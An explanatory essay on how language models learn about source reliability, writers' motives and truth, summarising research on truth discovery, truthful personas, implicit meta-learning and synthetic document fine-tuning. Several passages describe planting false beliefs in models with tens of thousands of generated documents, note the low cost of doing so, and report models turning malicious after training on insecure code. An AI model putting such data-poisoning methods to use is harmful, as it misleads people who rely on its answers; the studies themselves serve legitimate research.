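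In one of their examples, four pages say that Barack Obama is American and two say that he is Kenyan. Suppose each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page then multiplies the odds of its own answer, compared with any one alternative, by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. Four pages give 15⁴ and two give 15², so the probability that he is American is 99.5%. Even a page that was right only 20% of the time would multiply the odds by 2.5, because independent errors rarely coincide. That advantage disappears when there is only one possible wrong answer, as with whether a supplement works, because every page that is wrong then gives the same answer.

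Dong and colleagues also had to separate the pages' mistakes from the far more common mistakes of their own extraction programs. They could do this because several programs read the same pages.

The trust scores contained information that popularity did not. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. When the researchers checked 100 websites with very high trust scores by hand, they judged 85 trustworthy. The average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the system started from facts in Freebase, an existing database, instead of the 80% guess. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for testing, which may explain some of the improvement.

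Dong and colleagues' method couldn't detect copying across billions of pages. An accurate page may also come from a writer with an interest in what readers believe. A supplement company can be right about its address, its founder and its ingredients, and wrong only in its claims about sleep. The method can score each type of fact on a website separately, but 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, too few to judge those pages individually this way.

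Later methods address parts of this. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) accounts for groups of AI systems that share a base model and so create a false majority, but its scores only rank the systems and don't give the probability that each is right. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rates each document's reliability by its type of source instead of by agreement, and uses the ratings to decide which documents a language model should see. The ratings add outside information, but someone has to set them correctly.

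### What a writer wants

Motive is harder to infer than accuracy, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. For any reward function, there is some planner, however strange, that would produce the observed behaviour.

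The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This doesn't work either. Take everything the supplement company does, including publishing its claim. These explanations all fit:

- The company wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- Its only goal is to do exactly what it does, and it is perfectly rational.
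- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always chooses the worst action for its goal.

Each of these explanations is about as short as an explanation can be, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a short extra instruction. The sensible account is that the company wants sales and pursues them fairly well. Reversing it gives another account, in which the company wants to lose sales and is fairly bad at losing them. A program can produce the reversed account by putting a minus sign on both the goal and the planner, much as the Dawid-Skene swap reverses both the answers and the accuracies.

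Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. But the sensible account might be the shortest way of generating the behaviour. Physicists could likewise explain everything with the "law" that exactly these events happen, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding real laws. This objection doesn't rule out the mirror image, however, which is only a few symbols longer than the sensible account, and a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

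Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, applies the result to text. A learner that reads psychology papers to discover what people want could instead explain the papers as mere behaviour, the way one might treat a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases would be enough for the learner to interpret the rest. In his pessimistic case, the three are so entangled that the learner's categories fail outside the labelled examples.

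The result applies more fully to an author's motives than to the author's claims. If a sleep supplement works, customers sleep longer, whatever anyone writes about it. A trial can settle whether they do, but no equally direct test shows what the company wants. A learner that has only text, however, gets the trial as another report. A reader who cares only about sleep also doesn't need a full account of the company's motives. The likelihood ratio is enough, meaning how much more likely the company's report is if the supplement works than if it doesn't.

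Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. The assumptions needn't be perfect. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far real behaviour can depart from several standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about goals.

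### Evidence that breaks the tie

One independently known fact can rule out a mirror image. If a trusted trial shows that supplement A works, then Ann and Bob can't be wrong about everything, and the table's other five answers follow. When errors follow a less regular pattern, a learner needs more known facts, and the author should have similar incentives to misreport them as to misreport the doubtful claims. For example, a company's giving its correct address is little evidence that its claims about sleep are honest.

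Chen and colleagues calculate how much such checks reveal. Suppose tests on known supplements show that reviewers approve at least 90% of those that work and reject at least 80% of those that don't. For a new batch, 60% of the reviews are favourable. If *θ* is the share of supplements that work, their favourable reviews make up at least 0.9*θ* of all reviews, so *θ* is at most 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Useless supplements get favourable reviews at most 20% of the time, so 0.6 is at most *θ* + 0.2(1 − *θ*), and *θ* is at least 50%. This range holds however the reviewers' errors are related, if the test results still apply. When Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic text, checking each model separately gave a range about half as wide as counting votes did.

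Predictions can be checked once their date passes. Suppose an adviser paid by a company gives each of the company's next ten trials a 90% chance of success, and only four succeed. If the 90% were right and the trials independent, a result this poor would happen about once in 7,000 times. That shows the adviser is unreliable, but not why. If the same adviser predicts other firms' trials accurately, ignorance becomes a poor explanation and motive a better one. An adviser could still build up a good record by being honest about small matters, then lie about a large one.

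The adviser's case works because the incentive changes while the adviser's skill stays the same. For a cleaner comparison, suppose sellers paid all of Brand X's reviewers and none of Brand Y's, and 80% of X's reviewers praise it while 60% of Y's do. If payment has no effect, X is more popular on its merits. If payment multiplies the odds of praise by 6, X's odds would have fallen from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3 without it. Only 40% of X's reviewers would then have praised it, making Y more popular on its merits. Both explanations fit the reviews, however many there are.

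Now suppose a researcher flips a coin to decide which reviewers of each brand get paid:

| Share who praise the brand | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Brand X | 80% | 40% |
| Brand Y | 90% | 60% |

Payment multiplies the odds by 6 for both brands, and Y is ahead in both columns. It matters that a coin decided who was paid. If the seller had instead paid customers who already liked the product, the paid customers would have been more favourable even if the money changed nobody's mind.

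*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem and a similar solution when language models judge answers. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. If each answer appears in only one style, a judge's verdicts can't separate the answer's quality from the judge's bias toward that style. In 48 sets of real judgments, every way of dividing the verdicts between quality and bias fit equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Showing the judge terse and elaborate versions of each answer made the bias measurable. The usual correction assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated, and it made rankings worse when better answers tended to be more elaborate. Likewise, a reader who marks down every product with paid reviews assumes that makers of good products buy reviews as often as makers of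 bad ones.

The coin flip measures the effect of payment, but it doesn't prove that Brand Y works, since unpaid reviewers may all be fooled by the same pleasant taste. Suppose a trial then finds that Y works and X does not, and that the percentages in the table hold for other supplements too, which two brands could hardly establish. A reader who gives a new supplement a 20% chance of working can now weigh a single review:

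| Review | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, unpaid | 60/40 = 1.5 | 27% |
| Praise, paid | 90/80 ≈ 1.1 | 22% |
| Complaint, unpaid | 40/60 ≈ 0.67 | 14% |
| Complaint, paid | 10/20 = 0.5 | 11% |

When a seller has paid for a review, praise in it is weaker evidence of the product's quality, but a complaint is stronger evidence of a fault. Statements against the speaker's interest are persuasive for this reason, but recognizing one requires knowing what the speaker's interest is. A seller may arrange for reviewers to admit a small fault so that their praise seems honest, and if a competitor secretly paid for the complaint, it wasn't against the reviewer's interest.

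## What does learning to predict text teach a model about writers and about the world?

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token. The model will learn about supplements, or about the people who sell them, only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

### A sum over worlds and authors

What somebody writes depends on what the world is like and on who is writing. A predictor that knows neither has to allow for every combination, so the probability it gives a text is a sum over all possible worlds and authors:

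P(text) = sum of P(world) × P(author) × P(text given that world and author)

One world might be a world where the supplement works, and an author here includes what the person knows and wants. (Multiplying the first two terms treats them as independent, which is a simplification, since useless products may attract a different kind of seller.)

Suppose half of all documents come from sellers, who praise every supplement, and half from a laboratory that praises only the one in five that work. Each document discusses two supplements. A model that ignored authors would give praise a probability of 60% both times. But if the first supplement is praised, there is an 83% chance that the author is a seller, and the chance of praise for the second rises to 87%. If the first is criticized, the author must be the laboratory, and the chance of praise for the second falls to 20%. Inferring the author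 cuts the average logarithmic penalty on the second verdict from 0.97 to 0.63 bits. Representing authors can therefore help a model predict text even if no document names one.

Predicting the text doesn't teach the model how many supplements work. Suppose that only one in ten works, and that the laboratory praises those and, by mistake, one in nine of the useless ones. It still praises 20% of supplements. Every document is as probable as before, so the penalty is the same and training can't favour the true account over the false one. The sellers' half of the text doesn't help, because sellers would write the same thing in either case.

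Training rewards knowledge of the world only where it helps to predict what somebody will write, but it often does. Most people who complete the sentence "The capital of France is" know the answer and have no reason to lie, so a model best predicts the next word by learning the fact.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the optimistic case that models trained only on text learn about the people who wrote it. In his account, a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, and then puts it into words. The account includes the world only through what authors believe about it. A model is given only the words, but it can predict them better by inferring the beliefs and desires behind them. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to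 infer something about what else such an author believes.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each wrote articles by listing ten things they believed. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles with no information about who wrote them. Partway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type, 89% of what it generated fitted that type's beliefs.

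The network had learned to tell the authors apart, but it had no way to learn which of them was right. Andreas never needed to specify which propositions were true, because the articles would have been the same whichever were true. He argues that there is no reason to expect such a model, taken as a whole, to hold any belief about a disputed proposition, since it holds beliefs only on behalf of the author it is imitating.

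He found a similar pattern in real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. That unit tracks the attitude a reviewer wants to convey, which is the same for a paid reviewer as for a delighted customer.

Andreas warned that models that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones, partly because of the identifiability problem. He suggested that annotating even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters did better on several tasks when they also received the author's earlier writing.

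### Do truthful authors have something in common?

No author is right about everything, so imitating individual authors doesn't by itself give a model a general notion of truth. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models get one by grouping authors. Reliable sources on medicine and on history may, for example, share a formal style or agree on certain facts. A model could then represent what such sources have in common as a "truthful persona" and use it on topics it has never seen a particular author write about.

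Researchers fine-tuned a model called Alpaca on true answers to questions that people often get wrong, then tested it on unrelated questions of the same kind. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. Since the training and test questions had no facts in common, the model had presumably learned which kind of author to imitate. It may also have learned to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of questions from another source, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error.

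Joshi and colleagues then trained a model on arithmetic equations written by simulated authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to be true. Some authors mostly used the true meanings and others mostly used the false ones. The model could predict how a usually truthful author would use an operator that author had not used before. In another version, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, and the authors did not fall into truthful and untruthful groups. The model then predicted that the most truthful test author would be wrong about the new operator, because the most similar training author had been wrong about it.

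So the grouping works when honesty in one area goes with honesty in another. But the researchers chose the true meanings at random, and nothing in the equations marked one group as the truthful one, so the mirror-image problem remained. In real text, it helps if the truthful group is also larger or easier to recognize. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features identify their truthful persona, or whether those features are related to truth.

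Later work made the idea more exact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, considered texts that make two factual statements, either both correct or both random. If a model works out from the first statement which kind of text it is reading, its average penalty on the second falls by

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂ (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of correct texts and the number of possible wrong answers is very large. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even that was enough. Their small model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 it began to separate true texts from false ones and became less confident after a false statement. When every training text was correct, the separation never appeared.

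A real model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, behaves similarly. It assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. That makes sense for a predictor, since an author who has just been wrong twice may well be wrong again.

It is less clear that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles and found that events labelled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In the true sentence "the minister did not resign", the resignation counts as false. The figure may therefore mainly show that some articles contain more denials than others. In their experiments, "true" also just means the answer that appears most often in training, so a supplement company could make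 a false claim count as true by repeating it on enough websites.

The current version of the agent view concerns chatbots. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that this Assistant may inherit values from fragments of many different speakers. Part of the evidence for this view is that models trained to write code with security holes go on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author if nobody requested it, but only of an obedient one if somebody did. If they are right, models already make inferences about a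 text's author during training, and the same text leads to different inferences when its context changes.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. One model told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then that it was correct, which few human authors would do. They think this was a failed attempt to simulate a coherent character. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if any odd behaviour can count as a failed simulation. The character a model plays also seems to affect what it represents as true. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that telling the model Gemma to play a liar reversed an internal signal that otherwise separated true statements from false ones. The effects were smaller in another model, Qwen.

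### One author or a wider world?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think it implausible that a capable model would simulate authors without modelling the world around them, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. For example, information about a company's competitors, the advertising rules and any lawsuit the company has just lost helps a model predict its next press release. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in the most detail, and distant things that have little influence on the author in less detail.

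This is a good argument that models learn about the world, but they learn only about the parts that affect writing. To predict supplement advertisements, a model needs information about customers' worries. Information about whether the pills work helps only if their effectiveness changes what people write, for example because disappointed customers complain.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to the view from a camera. The camera stands for the whole process by which events lead somebody to write something, the text reaches the internet and a developer collects it. A model has to represent both the world and this camera, since either can explain what appears in the data. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the image stays the same, so we can't learn from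 a perfect prediction of the image whether the diamond is there.

The same limit applies to prompts, which can show a model that someone wrote a claim but not that the claim is true. Putting "this supplement works" at the top of a prompt is evidence only that the document contains those words, and many such documents are advertisements. A user who adds "New York Times" may want the model to predict a real Times article, but anyone can type those words, and a model that predicts well should account for that.

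### Random errors and coherent ones

Some researchers have hoped that prediction favours the truth because truth is more orderly than error. A model can solve thousands of problems with one rule of algebra, but it has to memorize careless mistakes one at a time. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on contradictory mathematics.

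The main training text contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the errors were random slips. In the other, they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so a model could tell them apart only by the structure of the errors.

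Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Suppose errors can take ten forms, and a model with no preference gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model considers truth and error equally likely. He therefore added up the probability of every error that his program could have produced, and calculated

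share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P(all possible errors))

A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Share for correct answers, random errors | Share for correct answers, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
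| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models favored the correct answers only modestly. The usual comparison would have shown the correct answer winning 87% of the time. The smaller models' low scores don't mean they favored errors, because small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, models with 12 million or more parameters favored the correct answers, and the preference reached 59.4% at 86 million.

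No model preferred the truth to the consistent false rules. The scores are slightly below 50% mainly because the false answers were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter answers more probability. With answers of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he changed every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on. When false answers outnumbered true ones by 60 to 40, models favoured the consistent false rule in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20, in 90%.

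The one exception was a separate experiment in which a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answers had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov can't explain this, so it would be too strong to say that a consistent falsehood always does as well as the truth.

He has also withdrawn the explanation in his title, that models prefer whatever takes less space to store. If they did, a false system should do worse against the correct one as it becomes more complicated. An earlier version of the paper seemed to confirm this, because going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's success in the usual comparison from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the same change made almost no difference (47.9% to 47.8%). In another test, he increased the number of constants in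 a false rule from 1 to 64. The share for correct answers should have risen, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

Whether a model could predict the error did matter. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the rule for choosing among them in the training text. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for correct answers was about 55% when the choice was random and about 44% when it depended on a digit visible in the problem. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer the digit selected, so the lower share may reflect weaker confidence in the right answer rather than a preference for the wrong one.

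This matters for writers with incentives because a shared motive makes errors consistent. People who misremember a trial will get it wrong in different ways, but everyone selling a useless sleep supplement will write that it improves sleep. If Krestnikov's results carry over, prediction alone would filter out some of the inconsistent errors but few of the consistent ones. They may well not carry over, since he trained fairly small models, mostly on school mathematics, and makes no claim about commercial ones.

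### What is true and what merely sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that much larger models also have trouble with falsehoods that fit a pattern. They tested copies of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points in training. In one test, they gave a model a list of obvious statements marked true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge surprising truths, like "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and common misconceptions, like "Frogs are reptiles". A model that had learned to label statements by how plausible they sound would do well on the examples and badly on the later statements.

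The models switched back and forth between judging truth and judging plausibility, even late in training, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The clearest figures come from a related test in which the examples are arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3. The next question is 68 − 60, so a model that follows the sequence answers 4 and a model that does the subtraction answers 8. OLMo3 with 32 billion parameters got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

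Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text the model has seen most recently influences which kind it uses. In a small experiment, they continued training one model on text selected to favour one kind or the other, and its behaviour stabilised in the chosen direction. Larger models used the general method more often, but on harder tasks they also switched between methods.

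The model can probably subtract throughout, since it is unlikely to lose and regain that ability within 40 billion tokens. More likely, the rule it infers from the examples changes. The same may be true of the statements about Mercury and frogs. A developer who finds that one saved copy is good at telling true statements from false ones can't assume that a slightly later copy will be too.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

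A language model's probabilities are probabilities of words, so they don't directly reveal what the model has learned about the world. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show how three different probabilities can each be correct, depending on the question. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If people like writing about heads, "heads" might follow "the coin landed on" in 70% of texts, and a model that predicts text well should give "heads" a probability of 70%. Someone who has to guess the next flip and wants to be right as often as possible should say "heads" every time, so a model that imitates good guessers should give "heads" a probability close to 100%.

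The probability of the words matches the probability of the event if the writer saw the outcome, always reports it faithfully, and has only one way to word each outcome. The probabilities no longer match if the writer lies, or is honest but leaves out what seems obvious. For example, language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

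Wagner and Abend think many researchers have overlooked these differences. These researchers often treat the probability that a model produces an answer as its confidence in that answer. But a model with 60% confidence in someone's date of birth, and no better candidate, should give that date every time if the aim is accuracy. If it instead copied the spread of opinion among people, it would sometimes produce a completely confident claim that the Earth is flat.

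Wagner and Abend conclude that, of the common methods, only asking the model to state a probability in words is meant to estimate how likely an event is. The answer can still be wrong, since the model has to reason about something other than how often people write a given phrase, and the order in which the question lists the options can affect the answer. But this method allows the probability of the event to differ from the probability of the text. For example, a good predictor of supplement pages might give "improves" a probability of 99% after "our formula", and the same model could correctly answer 21% when a user asks how likely the supplement is to work.

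## Do models learn more from sources marked as reliable during training?

A model may learn to tell sellers from laboratories by how they write and still learn equally from both, because training penalises a badly predicted token in the same way whoever wrote it. A sensible reader, by contrast, would learn more from a source that had been right before than from one that had been wrong.

### Two random strings

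Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn more from reliable sources anyway. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on short statements and questions about 4,000 famous people. The "sources" were random strings of letters, called tags, so nothing in the model's earlier training could favour one over another. The experiment went as follows:

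1. The researchers replace each person's name with a random alias. A statement consists of a tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source called qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra.
2. One tag appears only on true statements. Separate documents contain questions about the alias with answers that fit, such as that xyz was a queen.
3. Another tag appears only on false statements. It might identify abc as Socrates, while the questions and answers show that abc lived in Britain.
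4. The model then trains on new statements about new aliases. Both tags appear again, but this time no questions show whether the statements are true.
5. The researchers ask about the new aliases and count how often the model answers as if the statements were true.

Nothing in step 4 rewards a model for treating the tags differently, and the model predicted both kinds of statement about equally well. Even so, it later answered more questions correctly about the aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 runs with different random strings. It was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias.

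Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it came from ordinary training rather than a procedure designed to produce it. Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Part of the reason may be that only larger models have learned enough about Socrates for an answer about Britain to conflict with his name. The researchers also found the effect in three other families of language model, in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in a network that classifies images. The effect therefore isn't specific to one model, though all the data were artificial.

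In this experiment, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training text. The questions and answers represent the world, and the researchers made sure the answers were correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that on the web, a popular conspiracy theory could make the sites that endorse it look reliable in the same way. A model that learns more from sources that agree with the other text will learn the truth faster only if most of that text is true.

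### When a good source is wrong

The researchers also tried sources that were right only some of the time. When half the statements with each tag were true, the tag made no difference. When 95% of the statements with one tag were true and only 5% with the other, the model was more likely to adopt a false statement with the reliable tag than a true one with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false statement and supported the true one.

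An ideal reader would let a trustworthy answer override a source's record of accuracy. If a source that is right 95% of the time says that xyz is Cleopatra, the odds are 19 to 1 that the claim is true. But if the answers are trustworthy, a single answer saying that xyz was a man rules it out. A company with a long record of accurate statements could exploit a model that gives that record too much weight.

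The effect also depended on word order. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, they saw the effect only if the name had come last in the statement. It disappeared when the tag was at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty". A model that reads from left to right has already predicted the name before it reaches such a tag, so the tag presumably has little chance to affect what the model learns. Many real sentences also name their source at the end, for example with "the company said".

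On the naming test, the model learned statements with a tag it had never seen before step 4 better than statements with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. The model may have learned to discount the bad source without learning anything special about the good one, like Reid's child, who believes everybody until he learns from experience to be more cautious. But when the researchers ran both stages of training together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so this explanation is only a guess.

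### How ordinary training could produce the effect

Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction, called its gradient. If a statement and the questions about it push in similar directions, learning the statement also improves the answers. Training on small random batches tends to produce parameters for which different examples push in similar directions. This agreement is useful when the statement is tagged as reliable, but it would make the answers worse when the statement is tagged as unreliable.

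Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions in a model that had completed only the first stage. New statements did push the model in a direction closer to that of their questions when they had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Larger batches, which should weaken the tendency, also weakened the effect. But they made the model worse at everything else too, so this evidence is less clear.

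Another possibility is that the model stores statements from the two sources differently and learns to look up only those from the reliable one. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal activity while it answered a question about an alias, to predict which tag had introduced that alias. The probes failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

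If the failed probes are a good guide, the model learned more from the better source but kept no usable record of which source each claim came from. Such a model would do part of what separation requires, by adjusting how much it learns from each source. But it would be unable to tell a user where a claim came from, and it would have trouble revising its beliefs if someone later exposed the source as a fraud.

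A simpler description is that the tags came to mean "is" and "isn't". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the model as inferring the source's reliability because it would explain facts scattered through the training text. Both descriptions fit the results, but neither explains why training should produce them. The researchers also skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when measured by the naming test, but not when measured by questions about other facts, such as the country where the person lived.

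### Forty thousand false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign that credibility matters when the documents look more like real text. They mainly wanted to find out how firmly a model can come to hold a false belief. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

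Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. One false claim they trained models on was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether a model would use the claim by asking for things like a program for a smart oven. They also told models that their recent training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The beliefs mostly survived. After the same kind of training, a reasoning model called Qwen noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

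Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and its strength depended on how plausible the claim already was. In their strictest test, the researchers gave a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then trained linear probes to find any consistent internal difference between true and false statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probes identify it as false? |
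|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier news | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | For 2 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

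Models also gave up claims of the last kind more quickly under pressure. The probes may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

To test the effect of credibility, the researchers had Claude rewrite the documents in several ways. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. None of these changes affected how far the trained model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened its belief on some tests. But the drop was largest on a test that used technical language, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

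Consistency and directness mattered much more. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented story in places, supported it only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief in the story became much stronger when Claude revised the documents to remove the contradictions or state the claim more clearly. Making the documents look realistic had much less effect.

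Even explicit warnings in the training documents had hardly any effect on what models learned. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief only in the claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Yet when the researchers showed the models such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it was false, so they could evidently use the warning in context.

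One variant did prevent belief. Models trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true no longer held the belief when the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the models play a role but not what they say in their usual persona. The same instruction at the top of a document, outside a conversation, weakened belief but did not always prevent it.

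Other work suggests that models treat information in context differently from information in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models prefer more credible sources when documents in front of them conflict. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to adopt whatever facts their prompt lists. Under repeated challenge, these models abandoned those beliefs more easily than models abandoned beliefs learned from synthetic documents.

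### Do the two studies conflict?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a source that had always been right with one that had always been wrong, while Slocum and colleagues compared respected names with invented names or no names, none of which had a record of being wrong. In the experiment with tags, the closest equivalent to an invented institution is the tag the model had never seen, which did better than the reliable one on the naming test. Both studies therefore fit a model that discounts sources with a bad record but gives no bonus for a good reputation. The weak point of this explanation is again the run with both stages together, where the reliable tag did get a bonus.

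The sources also differed in their track records. For each main tag, the training text covered about 1,000 people and confirmed or refuted every statement. A university's track record would have to come from the model's original training, where claims rarely appear next to a check on whether they are true. The warnings had no track record, so a model that learns about sources from experience might make little use of them.

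Another difference is the amount of text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim starts at odds of 1 to a million, each document from a respected university multiplies the odds by 1.01, and each document from an unknown blogger multiplies them by 1.005. If a model counted every document as independent evidence, 10,000 from the university would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³ and 10,000 from the blogger by about 10²¹. The model would be practically certain either way, so the difference in credibility wouldn't show. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because the everyday-language documents did lower some scores, which means the tests could register a weaker effect.

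A careful reader would treat 40,000 documents by one writer as little more than a single report. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating a full set with one commercial model costs about $80, which a supplement company could afford. The company would still have to get its documents into the training text, where they would make up a far smaller share than in these experiments.

An experiment could settle the question by giving named institutions a visible record of being right or wrong and then having each make a few new claims, but neither study did this.

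### Web addresses as labels

If a model can learn from a source's record, it might help to show the model where each document comes from. Developers usually discard that information before training. An early exception was CTRL, a model that Keskar and colleagues trained in 2019 on text preceded by "control codes", such as the web domain the text came from. The aim was to let users steer the output by choosing a code, which doesn't require the model to treat one source as more reliable than another.

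In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text, and found that the models memorised more of the biographies if a special token came before them. A label can therefore help a model retain more from a useful source. But the training text had no conflicting versions of the biographies, so the experiment doesn't show which version a model would learn if two sources disagreed.

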